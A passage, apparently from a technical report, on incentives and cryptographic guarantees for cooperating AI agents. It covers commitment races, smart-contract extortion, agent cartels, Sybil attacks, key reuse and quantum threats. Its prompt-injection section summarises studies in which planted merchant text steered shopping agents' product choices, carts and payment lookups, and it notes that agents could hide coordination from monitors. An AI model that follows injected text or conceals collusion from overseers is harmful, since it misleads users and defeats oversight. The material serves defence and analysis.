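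Limiting the payments that a contract may demand can make deals less unequal. If the pool capped signing fees at 1, A could get at most 4 and B would get at least 2. But Christoffersen and colleagues warn that such limits can reduce the total payoff. In one of their games, an ambulance stuck behind slow cars loses 100 points for every moment of delay, while each car loses 1. Everyone gains if the ambulance pays the cars to let it through, but a low cap on payments could prevent that deal.

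### Threats and the rush to commit first

If A can commit to demanding the larger share, so can B. Suppose each agent either makes this demand or stays flexible:

| | B stays flexible | B demands more |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 3, 3 | 1.2, 4.2 |
| **A demands more** | 4.2, 1.2 | 1, 1 |

If A commits first and B sees it, B does best to give way. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the other, even if it hasn't learned much yet. This is called a *commitment race*. Fast agents make the race worse, and on a ledger, those who order the transactions can sell the first position.

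Sealed commitments remove the advantage of speed, but both agents may still demand more. If B demands more with probability *p*, A gets an average of 3 − 1.8*p* by staying flexible and 4.2 − 3.2*p* by demanding more. The two are equal at *p* = 6/7. If both agents demand more with this probability, they clash 73% of the time and average about 1.5 each, half of what they would get by sharing.

Agents can avoid some clashes by adding an exception, such as "I demand more, but I will share equally if you have made the same offer." Two agents with this commitment get 3 each. The exception doesn't help against an agent whose demand has none. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) proposes a rule called "safe play" to exclude implausible commitments from the analysis. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can still be stable under this rule. But the rule describes how sensible players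 would choose, so it can't stop a badly designed agent from making a reckless commitment.

Commitment also makes extortion easier. Suppose B finds a flaw in A's product and demands 4 points for not publishing it. If B published, A would lose 7 points, but B would also lose 3 because the pool would expel B. A can therefore ignore the demand. Now suppose B locks 5 points in a smart contract that returns them only if A pays or B publishes. If A refuses, B loses 3 points by publishing and 5 by staying silent, so B will publish. A therefore does better to pay 4 points than to lose 7.

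A could protect itself by committing never to pay, since B would then gain nothing by threatening. But this works only if A commits first and B knows about it. Automatic threats are also dangerous because a false alarm can set them off. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the example of nuclear control systems, presumably built in the Soviet Union, that sensor readings alone could trigger, with no person who could be persuaded not to respond.

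The pool could refuse to enforce any contract that makes an agent worse off for declining it. This would still allow *assurance contracts*, which Chan and colleagues suggest for funding joint projects. For example, members could pledge money for a shared test machine and pay only if enough others pledge too. But the rule is hard to apply to B's threat, because the smart contract moves only B's own money and the harm to A happens elsewhere. On an open ledger, there may be nobody checking contracts. A can still go to the police, who can act if they can identify the company that runs B.

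### When cooperation harms outsiders

The payoff table for the pool could also describe two companies that sell security tests, where "share" means keeping prices high and "only take" means undercutting the other. Both companies earn more if neither undercuts, but their customers lose. The table omits that loss because it includes only the two players. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their own methods could support this kind of collusion.

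Cartels often break down because members secretly cut their prices. The tools that sustain cooperation in the pool would also help a cartel prevent this. Credentials show who belongs to the cartel. Each member can prove that its price is above the agreed minimum without revealing its customers, and a smart contract can take a cheating member's deposit. Reid and colleagues also warn that agents might hide their coordination inside ordinary-looking messages to evade monitoring.

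Competition law is the main response to price-fixing by agents. In the United States and the European Union, for example, rivals may not agree on prices, whatever technology they use, and the authorities can fine the companies behind the agents. Courts also refuse to enforce such agreements, but a smart contract runs whether or not its terms are legal, so the authorities have to act against the companies or whoever runs the commitment device. They have a harder case if agents arrive at high prices without agreeing on them.

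Cryptography can help investigators as well as cartels. Many authorities reduce the fine for the first cartel member to confess, and a signed contract gives that member strong evidence against the others. A careful cartel would avoid signatures and use methods that leave no proof for outsiders, such as a secret handshake.

A marketplace could respond by requiring every agent that trades there to use a group signature, which an outside body could open during an investigation. This works only if the cartel doesn't control the opening key. Even then, companies can make their agreement elsewhere, and investigators would learn from the marketplace signatures only who charged which price.

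### Newcomers without an accepted issuer

A new company may be honest but lack a credential from an issuer the pool accepts. It then can't earn a reputation, because no member will deal with it. Existing members may like this arrangement, since a rival that gets no flaw reports stays vulnerable for longer. In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, the models didn't treat agents without a history worse than proven cooperators. The rules that companies set may therefore hurt newcomers more than the caution of the companies' agents does.

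An issuer that connects newcomers with the pool can charge for the connection. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* mentions the Myerson value, a rule for dividing a joint gain that rewards players who enable others to communicate. Suppose a newcomer and a member can gain 6 together, but only by dealing through one issuer. Under the Myerson value, all three get 2 each. If the newcomer and the member could deal directly, they would get 3 each.

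The pool can reduce this harm by accepting several competing issuers. It can also publish its admission rules, give reasons for each refusal and allow appeals to someone who isn't a competitor. But the pool needs an organisation that can adopt these measures. Reid and colleagues distinguish groups with agreed rules from open environments, where no central authority governs the agents. A newcomer to an open environment may have nobody to appeal to.

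The pool could also admit newcomers without an issuer if they contribute reports before receiving any. A newcomer loses 1 on each unreturned report, because it gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by not dealing. After admission, honest sharing earns it 3 per exchange, a gain of 2 over not dealing. If the pool asks for five reports, an honest newcomer makes up this loss after three exchanges. A company that plans to take once and disappear gains only 4, so it loses 1 overall.

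Newcomers would have to give more reports if cheats could take from the pool several times before the members noticed. The requirement also applies to honest newcomers, and a small company may not have five reports to give. Existing members receive the reports, so they have a reason to ask for too many, and someone else should set the number.

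## How can the guarantees fail?

An attacker who wants B's signature on a harmful text will usually find it easier to mislead B, obtain its key, join the pool under many names, or deceive the operator that issues credentials than to break the signature scheme. A large quantum computer would also let an attacker break some of the schemes.

### Misled signers

If A treats B's signature as the wish of B's principal, A is assuming that B's model understood that wish and acted on it. But a language model receives its principal's instructions and everyone else's text in the same form, so an outsider can write text that changes what the model does, an attack called *prompt injection*.

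Suppose an attacker puts up a web page that falsely announces a fix for the flaw described in A's report. B reads the page, signs a notice that its promise has expired, and publishes the report. Nobody has stolen B's key or forged anything, and B has kept its promise as it understood it.

Several research teams tested such attacks on AP2 in 2026. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for basketball shoes. Text planted in a product description made the agent rank the attacker's product first in all 10 trials. Requests from a malicious user exposed another user's data in 2 of 10. Both results come from very few trials on one task with one model.

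Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran much larger tests on AP2's own sample software. Their attacker was a merchant who could write product descriptions:

| What the merchant's text changed | Success rate | Scenarios | Visible in the requests or signed records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose payment details the agent looked up** | 90% | 50 | yes |
| **The items, prices or total in the cart** | 56% | 50 | yes |
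| **Which of the displayed products the agent chose** | 73% | 90 | no |

The rates for lookups and carts come from the small Gemini model that AP2's samples used by default, and the rate for choices comes from its successor. These rates are probably higher than a first attempt would achieve, because the researchers kept improving the wording, and success at lookups rose from 32% to 90% over three rounds.

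The merchant only had to make a false factual claim about the products to change the agent's choice. The text contained no instruction, so training a model to ignore instructions in data does not address this attack. The claim worked on all seventeen Google models tested, at rates from 23% to 73%, and on GPT-5.5 at 41%. It worked on Claude Opus 5 in only 1% of cases, because that model checked the claim or suggested another product. Google's consumer assistant rejected the claim in all 8 trials in which a user pasted it into the chat, but followed it in all 12 trials in which the assistant read it on a web page, which is how a merchant's text normally reaches an agent.

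Messaging protocols have weaknesses too. Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABreak*, used language models to turn A2A's specification into a formal model. They found 11 weaknesses that an attacker can exploit without breaking the protocol's rules, even if everyone turns on the optional protections. For example, A2A doesn't tie a conversation to an owner, so one authenticated client can add tasks to another client's conversation and read what it already contains. The researchers analysed the specification rather than particular agents, so they did not measure whether such attacks succeed in practice.

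### Keys outside the model, and approval

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. That seems justified. According to results cited in *AutoPI* (2026), attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences tested, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these. Defences have also received less study than attacks. *SoK* (2026) found 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 42 test an attack or failure, and only 16 of the 42 also test a defence.

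Limiting what a misled model can do is more reliable. A separate program or chip can hold B's key and sign the texts that the model submits. The model then can't reveal the key, because it has no access to it. AP2's *Privacy and Security* applies the same principle by keeping card data away from shopping agents. But a program that signs everything it receives will also sign the attacker's text, so it needs rules. In the pool, it could sign a release notice only if the operator's signed confirmation of the fix is attached. The false web page would then fail, though an error in the rule could still let other bad texts through.

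In tests by Louck and colleagues, a list of permitted payees stopped all 634 redirected payments, and a price ceiling stopped all 534 inflated prices. Neither would have stopped the 597 unrequested items that merchants added without raising the displayed total. AP2 supports such limits, but its sample agent for purchases made with the user present left them unset.

The researchers therefore added two checks. The agent gets a single-use token for its own user's session, so it can't look up anyone else's payment details. Every line in the cart must also match a product and price that the merchant displayed. In their tests, these checks blocked the manipulated lookups and carts without rejecting legitimate purchases. But the checks accepted all 68 carts in which the merchant had only changed the agent's choice, since those carts matched the listing exactly.

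For such cases, the researchers ask the user to confirm any product that costs more than the cheapest one that meets the request. This rule flagged all 68 carts, but it also flagged 16 of 24 legitimate purchases. In all 16, the user had stated no budget. The rule can't help if the attacker's product is the cheapest.

Approval works only if a person reads and understands the request. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 48 threats to AP2, assuming attackers can't forge signatures, and rates eight as high risk. In one demonstration on the researchers' own test system, a user wants a camera for at most $50. The merchant says checkout may need some headroom, and the user approves a limit of $80 with no restriction on who receives the money. The merchant then charges $80. The researchers recommend that the approval screen show the exact limit, state plainly when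 any payee is allowed, and refuse a limit above what the user asked for.

Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo of NIST warned of "consent exhaustion", which sets in when people face too many requests. At the same conference, Dominic Forrest of the identity company iProov said that some people already have over a hundred agents working for them. He also pointed out that a passkey, a login key stored on a device, can't show whether a person or an agent approved an action. iProov's answer is a live face check, which is better evidence that a person was present but doesn't show that they understood what they approved.

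### Copied keys

Even if B's model is never misled, A can attribute a signature to B only if nobody else can use B's key. This is hard to ensure in software. Otsuka and colleagues note that anyone with a model's weights can run many instances of it, and that only a link to particular hardware can guarantee that an instance is unique.

Copies of an agent can even reveal their key by accident. In the earlier Schnorr example, B had the private key 7, picked the random number 4, and sent *K* = 16. Suppose B's operator takes a snapshot at that moment and later starts two copies from it. Both remember the 4:

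1. One copy receives the challenge 3 and answers 4 + 3 · 7 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11.
2. The other receives the challenge 5 and answers 4 + 5 · 7 = 39, which is 6 modulo 11.
3. Anyone who sees both conversations can subtract one answer from the other. The 4 cancels out, which leaves 6 − 3 = (5 − 3)*x*, or 3 = 2*x*.
4. So *x* = 3/2, which is 7 modulo 11 because 2 · 7 = 14 leaves 3. This is B's private key.

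An attacker can find these cases by looking for a repeated *K*. The same calculation works for signatures, where the challenges are hashes of different messages. In 2010, hackers computed the key that Sony used to sign software for the PlayStation 3, because Sony had used the same random number for every signature. That year, Ristenpart and Yilek showed that a web server restored more than once from the same snapshot could expose its signing key.

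Many signature schemes now avoid this with a *deterministic nonce*. The nonce is the number *k* that a signer must never use for two different messages, and B computes it by hashing its private key together with the message. Two copies that sign different messages therefore get different nonces. If they sign the same message, the nonce, challenge and answer are all the same, so an observer has only one equation for two unknowns.

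This doesn't help in the interactive protocol, where B has to send *K* before it knows the challenge. An agent that may be restored from snapshots should instead sign A's fresh random number as an ordinary message. An attacker who can disturb the hardware during signing might still get two different challenges for one nonce, so some implementations also include fresh random data in the hash to make that harder. If the random data repeats, different messages still produce different nonces.

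Copies are also dangerous in the anonymous schemes that reveal a member's secret if it sends two messages on one occasion. Two copies of an honest agent B could each send a message on the same occasion without knowing of each other, and the pool would expel B for a mistake in its backups. B's operator needs a single counter outside the copies to record which occasions B has used.

With deterministic nonces, signing no longer exposes the key, but every copy that holds the key can still sign. A security chip can sign for all the copies without releasing the key, so a thief who copies B's files doesn't get the key unless the chip has a weakness. An intruder can still use the chip to sign for as long as they control B's machine.

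If a thief gets B's key, A needs to know which signatures came before the theft. B could also sign a promise, break it, and then falsely claim that someone had stolen its key. The pool can prevent most such disputes by recording each promise in a dated public log. B is then bound by every promise logged before it reported the theft, including any that a thief signed before B noticed.

### Lent and relayed credentials

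B may also let an outsider, D, use its credential, sometimes just for convenience. Biometric Update mentions an August post by NIST's cybersecurity centre about people who share too many of their own credentials with their agents.

In 2001, Camenisch and Lysyanskaya proposed to discourage lending by basing all of a holder's credentials on one secret. If B gives D the secret for the pool, D can also use B's other credentials. The pool could also require B to leave a deposit that anyone who knows the secret can withdraw. But B can keep the secret and answer the challenges that D receives. A can't detect this, because the answers do come from B's secret. A chip that never releases the secret doesn't prevent this either, so the pool can at most limit how often each credential works.

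D can sometimes get B's answers without B's agreement. D tells A that it is B, and A sends D a random number to sign. D then contacts B, presents that number as its own challenge, and passes B's signature on to A. To prevent this, B must sign the number together with the name of the agent it is dealing with. The signature then covers D's name instead of A's, so A rejects it. B should also sign a value tied to the encrypted connection, in case D can impersonate A.

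Intermediaries can similarly misuse credentials that pass through them. Lotfi and colleagues point out that A2A authenticates each connection separately and doesn't pass on the original sender's identity. If an agent hands an intermediary a task along with a database credential, the intermediary can keep the credential and use it for itself, and the database can't detect this. Signed delegation grants limit the damage, because an intermediary can misuse them only within their scope and under its own name.

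### One company with many identities

A vote or a majority of witnesses is meaningful only if different names belong to different parties. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research showed how hard this is to ensure without a central authority. Suppose every newcomer has to solve a computing task to prove that it is a separate machine. The task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so a company with fifty times that member's computing power can pass as fifty newcomers. If newcomers can solve their tasks at different times, the company can reuse its machines to create as many identities as it likes. Members could vouch for newcomers instead, but once there are enough false identities, those identities can vouch for one another.

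Sun and colleagues consider agents more susceptible to Sybil attacks than people. The pool has three main remedies, and they work best together.

**Costly entry.** Suppose the pool has 40 members and decides by majority whom to expel. An attacker needs 41 false members to outvote them, which costs $20,500 if the fee for joining is $500. That would deter someone with a grudge but not someone who wants a report worth $1 million. The fee also burdens honest newcomers. If a point in the payoff table is worth $10, sharing earns an honest member $20 more per exchange than refusing to deal, so a newcomer needs 25 exchanges to recover the fee. A refundable deposit would be easier on newcomers, but also on attackers. At 5% annual interest, an attacker who isn't caught would lose only about $85 by locking up $20,500 for a month.

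**One credential per principal.** The operator can give each company a single credential, however many agents it runs. It can do this without learning the company's name if a public registry certifies one secret per company. An applicant computes a tag from its secret, like the tags that expose a second vote, and proves that the registry certified that secret. A second application would repeat the tag, so the operator can reject it. An attacker can still obtain several credentials by registering shell companies or paying real ones for the use of theirs. Self-distinction in handshakes has the same limitation.

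*How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) limits how many times each holder can use an anonymous credential in a given period. If the limit is ten requests a day, B attaches to each request a tag that is in effect a hash of its secret, the date and a number from 1 to 10. B also proves in zero knowledge that the number is in that range. The tags look unrelated, but an eleventh request would have to repeat one. If B runs a thousand copies of itself, they share the ten requests, and so does anyone who borrows B's credential.

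With a limit of ten requests per credential per day, an attacker with twenty credentials still gets 200. The limit is also hard to set, because a busy honest agent may need fifteen requests while a quiet one needs three and can sell the rest. Members must also compare the tags they receive, because otherwise B can show the same ten tags to both A and C and make twenty requests. In the 2006 scheme, anyone who later compares two requests with the same tag can identify B, but only after B has received what it asked for.

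### Failures of the issuer

The operator may admit a company because of false documents, a mistake or a bribe, and the resulting credential looks like any other. Agents' descriptions of themselves are a particular risk. Lotfi and colleagues note that in A2A a rogue agent can claim a skill it doesn't have, receive confidential data for the task, and return invented results. If the operator copies such a claim into a credential, the false claim becomes more believable.

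The pool can require approval from two separate issuers. If each wrongly admits 2% of bad applicants, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.04% of bad applicants get past both. But if both issuers rely on the same company registry, a false entry there will mislead them both. Requiring two approvals also turns away more honest applicants. If each issuer wrongly rejects 5% of them, again independently, nearly 10% fail at least one check.

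A stolen issuing key does more damage than a wrong admission, because the thief can create any number of members. In 2011, an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified websites, issued more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one to intercept the connections of around 300,000 Google users, mostly in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which made its genuine certificates useless too, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

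In the small-number group signature, the issuer's secret was 3. A thief who learns it can pick *x* = 2 and compute *W* = 2^(1/5). Since 1/5 is 9 modulo 11, *W* is 2⁹, which is 6 modulo 23. The pair (6, 2) passes every check, because 6⁵ is 2 modulo 23. If the opener decrypts one of the thief's signatures, it gets 6 and finds no such member, so it knows that someone has forged a membership but can't tell who. With anonymous credentials that have no opener, the forgery may go unnoticed. The operator has to choose a new key and issue every member a new credential, which it should be able to do quickly.

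The operator can make theft harder by splitting its key among five machines, any three of which can issue a credential together. A thief then has to break into three of them. The people or programs that run these machines can still approve a false applicant, so splitting the key doesn't replace the admission check.

Public records make forgeries easier to detect. After DigiNotar, browser makers began requiring certificate issuers to record their certificates in public logs, where website owners can look for certificates they never requested. A pool that uses a Merkle tree can publish all the hashes at the bottom of the tree, so that members can count them and notice if, for example, the operator announced 40 members but the tree has 41 entries. But a log reveals a false certificate only after the issuer has made it, and only if someone looks.

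Revocation fails when verifiers use an old list. Suppose the operator expels C at 9 a.m. and members next download the list at midnight. If C makes 100 exchanges an hour, it can cheat 1,500 times before anyone refuses it. An attacker may also block the new list so that members keep using the old one. Each list should therefore have an expiry time, after which members accept no credentials until they get a new list.

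If members refuse to cooperate whenever they can't check for revocations, an attacker who takes the operator's server offline can stop all cooperation in the pool. Web browsers have often accepted certificates when they couldn't reach the revocation server, which lets an attacker who controls the network use a revoked certificate. The pool can reduce the problem by distributing signed lists through many servers. For reports of unpatched flaws, it should probably accept some interruptions, since members can share a report later but can't take it back.

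Old evidence also depends on the issuer. Aviv and colleagues warn that after an issuer changes its keys, an arbitrator may be unable to establish which keys verifiers trusted when someone signed. The pool should keep dated copies of its keys and revocation lists for as long as its members may want to rely on each other's promises.

### What a quantum computer would break

Schnorr signatures, RSA and pairings all depend on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly on ordinary computers. In 1994, Peter Shor found a method that would let a large quantum computer solve them quickly. In 2025, Craig Gidney of Google estimated that a machine with fewer than a million imperfect quantum bits could break a 2048-bit RSA key in under a week. In 2019, he had co-written an estimate of 20 million. No machine was close to either number when he published the newer estimate, and nobody knows when one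 will be.

Hash functions and symmetric encryption are much less exposed to quantum attacks. The best general quantum attack reduces a search through 2²⁵⁶ keys to about 2¹²⁸ steps, which is still infeasible.

The guarantees that do fail would fail at different times:

| | What a quantum attacker could do | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Schnorr and RSA signatures** | compute the private key and forge | signatures that nobody can prove are older than the attack |
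| **Traffic encrypted with keys from RSA or elliptic curves** | recover the keys and read it | everything anyone has recorded |
| **Pedersen commitments** | open them to a different value | commitments not yet opened |
| **Perfectly binding commitments based on discrete logarithms** | read the sealed value | every commitment anyone has kept |
| **Hash commitments with a 256-bit hash and salt** | nothing practical, as far as anyone knows | nothing known |

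A forger can't deceive someone who checked a signature last year, so agents can wait until shortly before quantum computers arrive to replace their signature schemes. Promises that have to stay valid for decades need more care. Aviv and colleagues list the ageing of stored signatures as a threat to AP2, because a dispute may arise after forgery has become possible. If B's signed promise is in a dated log that relies only on hashes, A can still show that the signature existed before anyone could have forged it.

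Encrypted traffic is the more urgent problem, because outsiders may already be storing it to decrypt later. Suppose customer data in a report has to stay secret for ten years, the pool needs three years to change its encryption, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in twelve years. The last data sent under the old encryption has to stay secret until year thirteen, so the pool should have started the change a year ago.

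How a quantum computer could break a commitment depends on whether its hiding or its binding is perfect. A Pedersen commitment hides its value perfectly, so no quantum computer can reveal it. But an agent with such a computer could find the discrete logarithm of *H* and open the commitment to any value, as A did in the toy group when it opened a commitment to 3 as a 7. This doesn't affect a commitment that B made in 2026 and opened in 2027, but it matters if B is supposed to open the commitment in 2045, when it might have a quantum computer.

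A perfectly binding scheme has the opposite problem, because a quantum attacker can recover the sealed value. A seals *v* by publishing two points, *rG* and *vG* + *rH*. The point *rG* fixes *r*, so A can never change *v*. In the toy group, where *H* = 4*G* and multiples count modulo 11, A seals 3 with *r* = 5 and publishes 5*G* and 23*G*, which equals *G*. A quantum attacker computes 5 from 5*G*, subtracts 5*H* = 20*G* from *G*, and gets 3*G*, which reveals the 3. Anyone who stored the two points can do this years later, and A can't prevent it.

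A quantum attack would also affect the anonymous schemes differently. A group signature of the kind described earlier contains the signer's identifying value in encrypted form. A quantum attacker could compute the opener's private key from its public key and identify the signer of every past signature. A BBS showing contains no such ciphertext, so old showings would stay unlinkable, but the attacker could compute the issuer's secret key and issue itself new credentials.

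### Replacements, and what is missing

In August 2024, NIST published its first three standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, which runs on ordinary computers but is meant to withstand quantum attacks. ML-KEM replaces the key exchange behind encrypted connections, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA replace current signature schemes. In March 2025, NIST chose HQC as a second method for exchanging keys, with the standard planned for 2027. So in 2026 the basic tools were available, and the main work was to build them into other protocols. NIST's draft timetable would end the use of RSA and elliptic-curve signatures in US government systems after 2035.

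The replacement signatures are larger. A Schnorr signature is about 64 bytes, while a signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA is 2,420. A delegation request with three signatures would grow from about 200 bytes to over 7,000. That is manageable for agents that exchange long messages, but awkward where a protocol leaves little room for signatures.

The new methods are also less tested. In 2022, researchers broke SIKE, a key-exchange candidate that had survived several rounds of NIST's selection, with an attack that took about an hour on one ordinary processor core. Many browsers and servers therefore combine ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve exchange, so an attacker has to break both to read the traffic.

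Anonymous credentials have no comparable replacement. BBS lets a holder prove possession of a signature without showing it. NIST's standards cover ordinary signatures, but none allows this. Researchers have built lattice-based credentials that do, but a single showing typically takes tens to hundreds of kilobytes, compared with a few hundred bytes for BBS. No major standards body had adopted such a scheme by the time NIST issued its first standards.

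Blazy and colleagues built quantum-resistant tags for secret handshakes by adapting EPID, an anonymous signature scheme designed for security chips. They also mention another recent quantum-resistant handshake, which uses blind signatures and, like theirs, is a research design.

A pool can prepare for quantum attacks now by relying more on hash functions. A Merkle tree of members needs only a hash function, but the zero-knowledge proof that hides a member's place in the tree must also resist quantum attacks. A quantum attacker could use Bulletproofs to prove false statements. Proofs built from hashes avoid this problem, though they are usually much longer.

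The simplest option is to issue each member a batch of single-use SD-JWT credentials signed with ML-DSA. The signatures alone take up about 240 kilobytes per hundred credentials, which a server can easily store. But members have to trust the operator not to help verifiers link the credentials, and BBS would not require that trust.
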